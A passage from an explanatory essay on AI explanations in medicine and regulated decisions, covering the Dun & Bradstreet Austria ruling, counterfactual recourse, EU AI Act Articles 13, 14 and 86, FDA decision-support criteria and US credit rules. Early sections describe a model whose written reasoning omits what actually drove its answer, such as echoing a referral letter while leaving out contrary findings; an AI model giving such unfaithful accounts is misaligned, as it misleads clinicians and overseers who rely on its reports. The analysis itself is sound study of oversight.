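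Written reasoning that accurately describes how a model reached its answer may still be of little use to a doctor. If it showed that the model had based its answer on the referral letter, the doctor would know to discount the answer but would know no more about the disease. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* similarly notes that its explanations described how the system had reached its advice about a car but added no evidence about the car. This view is close to Fok's theory that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer, and it implies that developers should aim for arguments that are quick to check.

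An argument can mislead through what it omits, even if every statement in it is correct. Suppose a patient is short of breath and their letter says "probably pneumonia". Influenced by the letter, the model cites the patient's fever, cough and a cloudy patch on the X-ray, all of which are present and fit pneumonia. A doctor who checks each statement will find no mistake, but the model has left out the patient's swollen leg, which suggests that a blood clot has travelled to the lung.

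Faithfulness also matters when the doctor gives weight to the model's opinion as well as its argument. Suppose she has read the letter, examined the patient and put the chance of pneumonia at 50%. The model says pneumonia, and it is right 80% of the time whether or not patients have the disease. If it judged the case independently of her evidence, its agreement should raise her estimate to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

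If the model only repeated the letter, she has already taken that information into account and should stay at 50%. But the model could cite the same fever and cloudy patch whether it repeated the letter or judged the case independently, so she would need a faithful account of its reasoning to know whether she has a second opinion.

How much faithfulness a clinician needs therefore depends on how much of the decision she can check. When the deciding findings are visible on the scan, a checkable argument can be enough if she looks at the whole patient and not just the findings it lists. It is not enough when she has no time to look up a claim, or when she believes the model mainly because of its record. A hospital investigating a series of mistakes also needs to know what drove the answers, since sound-looking arguments could hide a common cause.

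As long as nobody can guarantee that a model's written reasoning is faithful, it is safer to read the reasoning as an argument for a diagnosis than as a record of how the model reached it. Software could make the argument less one-sided by also asking the model for findings that count against its diagnosis. The swollen leg might then appear on the screen, although Spitzer and colleagues did not test that format.

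## Credit and other regulated decisions: explanations the law requires

Someone who is refused credit knows only what the lender tells her about the decision, whereas a radiologist who doubts a language model's diagnosis can look at the scan again. Several laws therefore require companies to explain decisions such as credit refusals. Under other laws, a person who makes decisions with a model's help should be able to understand its output and overrule it.

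### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court documents as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes such a decision. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score indicated very good credit, which contradicted the earlier rating.

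An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The company added nothing, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again. The judges asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these disclosures.

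The judges referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. The company must provide this even if its model is complicated. If the real result differed from the one she was sent, the company must explain how it reached the real one.

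The Court of Justice requires an explanation to be both faithful and easy to understand, so that people can put their side of the case and contest the decision. A complex formula would not meet this standard, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either. The expert's formula would have had this problem, though it would have been faithful. Dun & Bradstreet's own account was easy to understand but apparently unfaithful.

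The duty falls on the credit agency because of the same court's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German agency. The court had held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. Without that ruling, the phone company could have said that it did not know how the score worked, and the agency could have said that it had not refused anyone anything.

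Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The court ruled that a country cannot rule out access in advance. A company that claims a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted.

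CK is therefore entitled to a true explanation, but not necessarily to the means of checking it. The authority may have to check it for her, which protects her only if it has staff who can test a scoring model.

### Finding the nearest record that would succeed

The Court of Justice suggested one form of explanation that might be clear enough, which is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that DiCE produced for students. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). For an applicant with record x and a model f, software looks for the record x′ that minimises

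λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output the applicant wants and d measures the distance between the two records. The software raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

Take an invented lender that calculates a score as income minus twice the applicant's debt, both in thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant earns €30,000 and owes €8,000, so she scores 14. Each of these changes would get her the loan:

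| Change | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 8 | 14 |
| Earn €6,000 more | 36 | 8 | 20 |
| Repay €3,000 | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Earn €2,000 more and repay €2,000 | 32 | 6 | 20 |

If d adds up the euros, repaying €3,000 is the nearest change. Wachter and colleagues instead divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If this is €10,000 for income and €4,000 for debt, the three distances are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.7, and earning more is the nearest change. The advice therefore depends on the choice of d, which is a good reason to offer several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest.

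Counterfactual explanations also work for neural networks, and anyone with access to the network can check one by running the network on the changed record, x′. There is no such simple check for the scores that LIME or SHAP produce. But small, odd changes can sometimes flip a network's output, so the search for a counterfactual may find a record that no real applicant would have. A counterfactual also leaves out whatever it does not change. If a lender advised an applicant to repay €3,000, she would not learn that it had counted her address against her, so the lender would also have to list the data it used.

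### Advice that nobody can follow

The applicant may be a nurse on a fixed pay scale who cannot earn €6,000 more. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes a person could make:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = "approve" and a ∈ A(x).

Here a is a set of changes, and A(x) contains the sets open to this applicant. Her age stays fixed, for example, and her years of education can only go up. If the nurse can earn at most €1,000 more and repay at most €2,000, the best score she can reach is 31 − 12 = 19. She has no recourse, meaning she cannot get the loan by her own efforts. For a model that is a weighted sum, the method can prove this, and an auditor could count how many refused applicants have no recourse. With a large neural network, a failed search may only mean that the software missed a set of changes that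 would work.

Even a change the applicant can make may not help if it affects other features. Suppose the nurse finds a job that pays €6,000 more but has to borrow €4,000 for a car to get there. Her income rises to 36 and her debt to 12, so her score falls from 14 to 12. The counterfactual held her debt fixed. A better search would need to account for how changes in one feature cause changes in another, which a lender's records of past loans do not show directly.

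An applicant can also raise her score without becoming more likely to repay. If the nurse borrows €3,000 from her brother to pay off part of her bank debt, her score reaches 20, but she owes as much as before. The lender may respond by changing the model, for example by raising the threshold to 22. Another applicant who was saving up €3,000 in the meantime would then be refused a second time after doing exactly what the explanation advised. The Court of Justice's ruling does not oblige the lender to honour the earlier explanation.

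Restricting the search to changes people can make can hide information they need to contest a decision. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" is useless as advice but could be excellent grounds for a complaint, and a restricted search would never produce it. An applicant may need one explanation to help her qualify next time and a different one to show that the lender treated her unfairly.

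### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that software makes alone. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a system's help, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, education or employment. Others, such as AI in many medical devices, are high-risk because they fall under product safety laws listed in Annex I. Under the Act, the developer is the "provider" and the organisation using the system is the "deployer".

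Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A system's instructions must state its accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. They must also state, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. They must describe any ability the system has to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider can apparently sell a system that cannot explain its output if that output is otherwise clear enough to use.

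Article 14 requires human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person adversely affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses in Annex III but not the products in Annex I, so a patient whose scan was processed by AI in a medical device would generally not have it.

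This summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, which will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that article's starting date as 2 August 2026.

In principle, people can already ask for these explanations, but the right may have little effect yet. It applies to decisions that use a high-risk system, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed to 2027, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then.

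Many systems may be exempt for longer, because the European Union exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. If a provider has sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same design. A bank could install a scoring model in November 2027 and keep it unchanged for years. The exemption's wording seems broad enough to cover Article 86 too. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

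Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a legal commentary from AlgoSoc, the article's practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. It could matter most where a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at a score. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The article requires only that they be clear and meaningful.

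### American software that clinicians can review

In the United States, an explanation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software at all. A law of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

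1. It is not meant to process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It is meant to let her "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that analyzes X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is still a device however well it explains its output. A model like the one for pneumonia, which uses findings that people have already recorded, might meet the criteria.

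According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends for the fourth criterion that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how its makers developed and validated the algorithm. Most of this information is about the model in general, and knowing how the makers tested a model does not tell a doctor why it recommends a drug for a particular patient. The information could still be useful, since a short warning about where a model fails helped people price unusual flats.

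The 2026 version is more lenient in that it more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. This may be less harmful than it seems, because GPT-4's list of five diagnoses helped radiologists less than its single answers did. The FDA will also consider the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation, the National Law Review reports. This fits the evidence that checking an explanation takes time.

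The weak point of the fourth criterion is that it concerns the software's intended use. Even if a company sincerely intends doctors to review each recommendation, busy doctors may accept them all. Software that qualifies is exempt from the FDA's checks on devices, so review by each doctor who uses it replaces outside review. The experiments with clinicians give little reason to think that the doctors' review is an adequate substitute.

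### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before neural networks became common, and they still do. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, known as Regulation B, an applicant can learn the specific, principal reasons. Telling her that she missed the minimum score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the rules, the reasons must be the actual ones, and more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason. The rules therefore strongly favor faithfulness and sparsity but do little for actionability, because the applicant does not learn how much longer she would have to stay at her address.

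Even with a simple formula, it can be unclear which reason comes first. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for ranking the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants. Suppose people who only just qualify for the invented loan earn €34,000 and owe €7,000 on average, while all applicants earn €32,000 and owe €4,000. The nurse earns €30,000 and owes €8,000.

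| Compared with | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just qualified | 4 | 2 | Income |
| All applicants | 2 | 8 | Debt |

Both answers are faithful to the formula. With two factors, the lender could list both, but with 50, the method determines which four the applicant sees.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed complex models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to a summary on JD Supra, lenders should understand their models well enough to give clear and accurate reasons, and buying a model from another company does not release them from this duty. In a further circular (2023), the CFPB said that lenders may not tick a reason on a sample form if it does not accurately describe why they refused credit.

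The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and the law firm WBK reports that the bureau withdrew several documents on refusals by AI. The withdrawals did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. But they did remove the regulator's explicit statement that a model's complexity is no defence. A court has now made the same statement for European companies.

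### Can a deep model meet these rules?

| Rule | Who should understand | Requirements it invokes | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | Person affected | Faithfulness, understandability, actionability (to contest) | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using the system | Understandability, disclosure of limits | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
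| AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | Understandability, appropriate reliance | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | Understandability, actionability (to contest) | Since August 2026, perhaps with little effect yet |
| US exemption for clinical software | Clinician | Understandability, appropriate reliance | In force |
| US credit refusals | Applicant | Faithfulness, sparsity | In force |

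None of these rules expressly requires the reasons to be consistent. Two applicants with almost identical records could receive different reasons, and each lender could still claim to have complied.

A deep network can probably satisfy Articles 13 and 14, which mainly require documentation and controls. A provider can measure any network's accuracy for different groups and let users ignore its output. It remains unclear how much transparency is "sufficient". Technical standards should clarify this, but they are late, which the European Union gives as one reason for the postponement.

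A lender that uses a deep network can list the inputs exactly and compute a counterfactual that anyone with access to the network can verify. The duties to give true reasons are harder to meet. To name the principal reasons for a decision, the lender would normally use a post-hoc method, and such methods often disagree about the same prediction. A lender that let a language model decide and passed on its written reasoning would take a greater risk, since the reasoning might leave out what drove the decision.

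For credit, an additive model like the one for pneumonia is the simplest solution, since credit records are also tables. The lender could read the points for each factor and would only have to choose a fair comparison. A lender that wants the extra accuracy of a deep network should at least test the reasons it gives for decisions, for example by changing the factors it names and checking that the decision changes.

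Whether a deep model can meet the FDA's fourth criterion depends on what "basis" means. If it means the computation, no large network qualifies, because no doctor can follow its computation. If it means the medical grounds, a language model might qualify by citing a guideline and the blood test, which the doctor can look up. The medical reading seems closer to the FDA's practice, because the disclosures it recommends do not require anyone to follow the computation.

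### Oversight on paper

The AI Act's oversight rules describe what people must be able to do, and a deployer could satisfy them without showing that anyone does it. The clinicians in the heat-map trial had a tool for interpreting the model's predictions and were free to ignore those predictions, yet they followed the biased model. A written reminder about over-reliance would have brought the software closer to complying with Article 14, but would not necessarily have made it safer.

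Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a loan officer reviews each refusal alongside an explanation of it. If she behaved like the people in the used-car experiment, who overrode about 38% of wrong advice and 25% of correct advice, she would approve about 38 good applicants and 225 bad ones. A loan officer surely knows more about loans than those participants knew about cars, so she would probably make fewer mistakes.

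Training might also help, but the 2026 amendment weakened one of the duties to provide it. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to "support the development" of that knowledge, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But Article 26, one of the postponed rules, will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

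Companies may also add a person to the process mainly to avoid the rules for automated decisions. Under European data protection guidelines, which the Court of Justice cites on other points, a company cannot escape those rules by fabricating human involvement. An employee who approves every refusal in a few seconds would be a plausible example.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. An inspector can check whether two people signed, but not how carefully they looked. To get better evidence in credit or medicine, regulators could ask deployers to mix cases with known errors into the normal workload and report how many of them staff catch and how often staff overrule the system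 when it is right.
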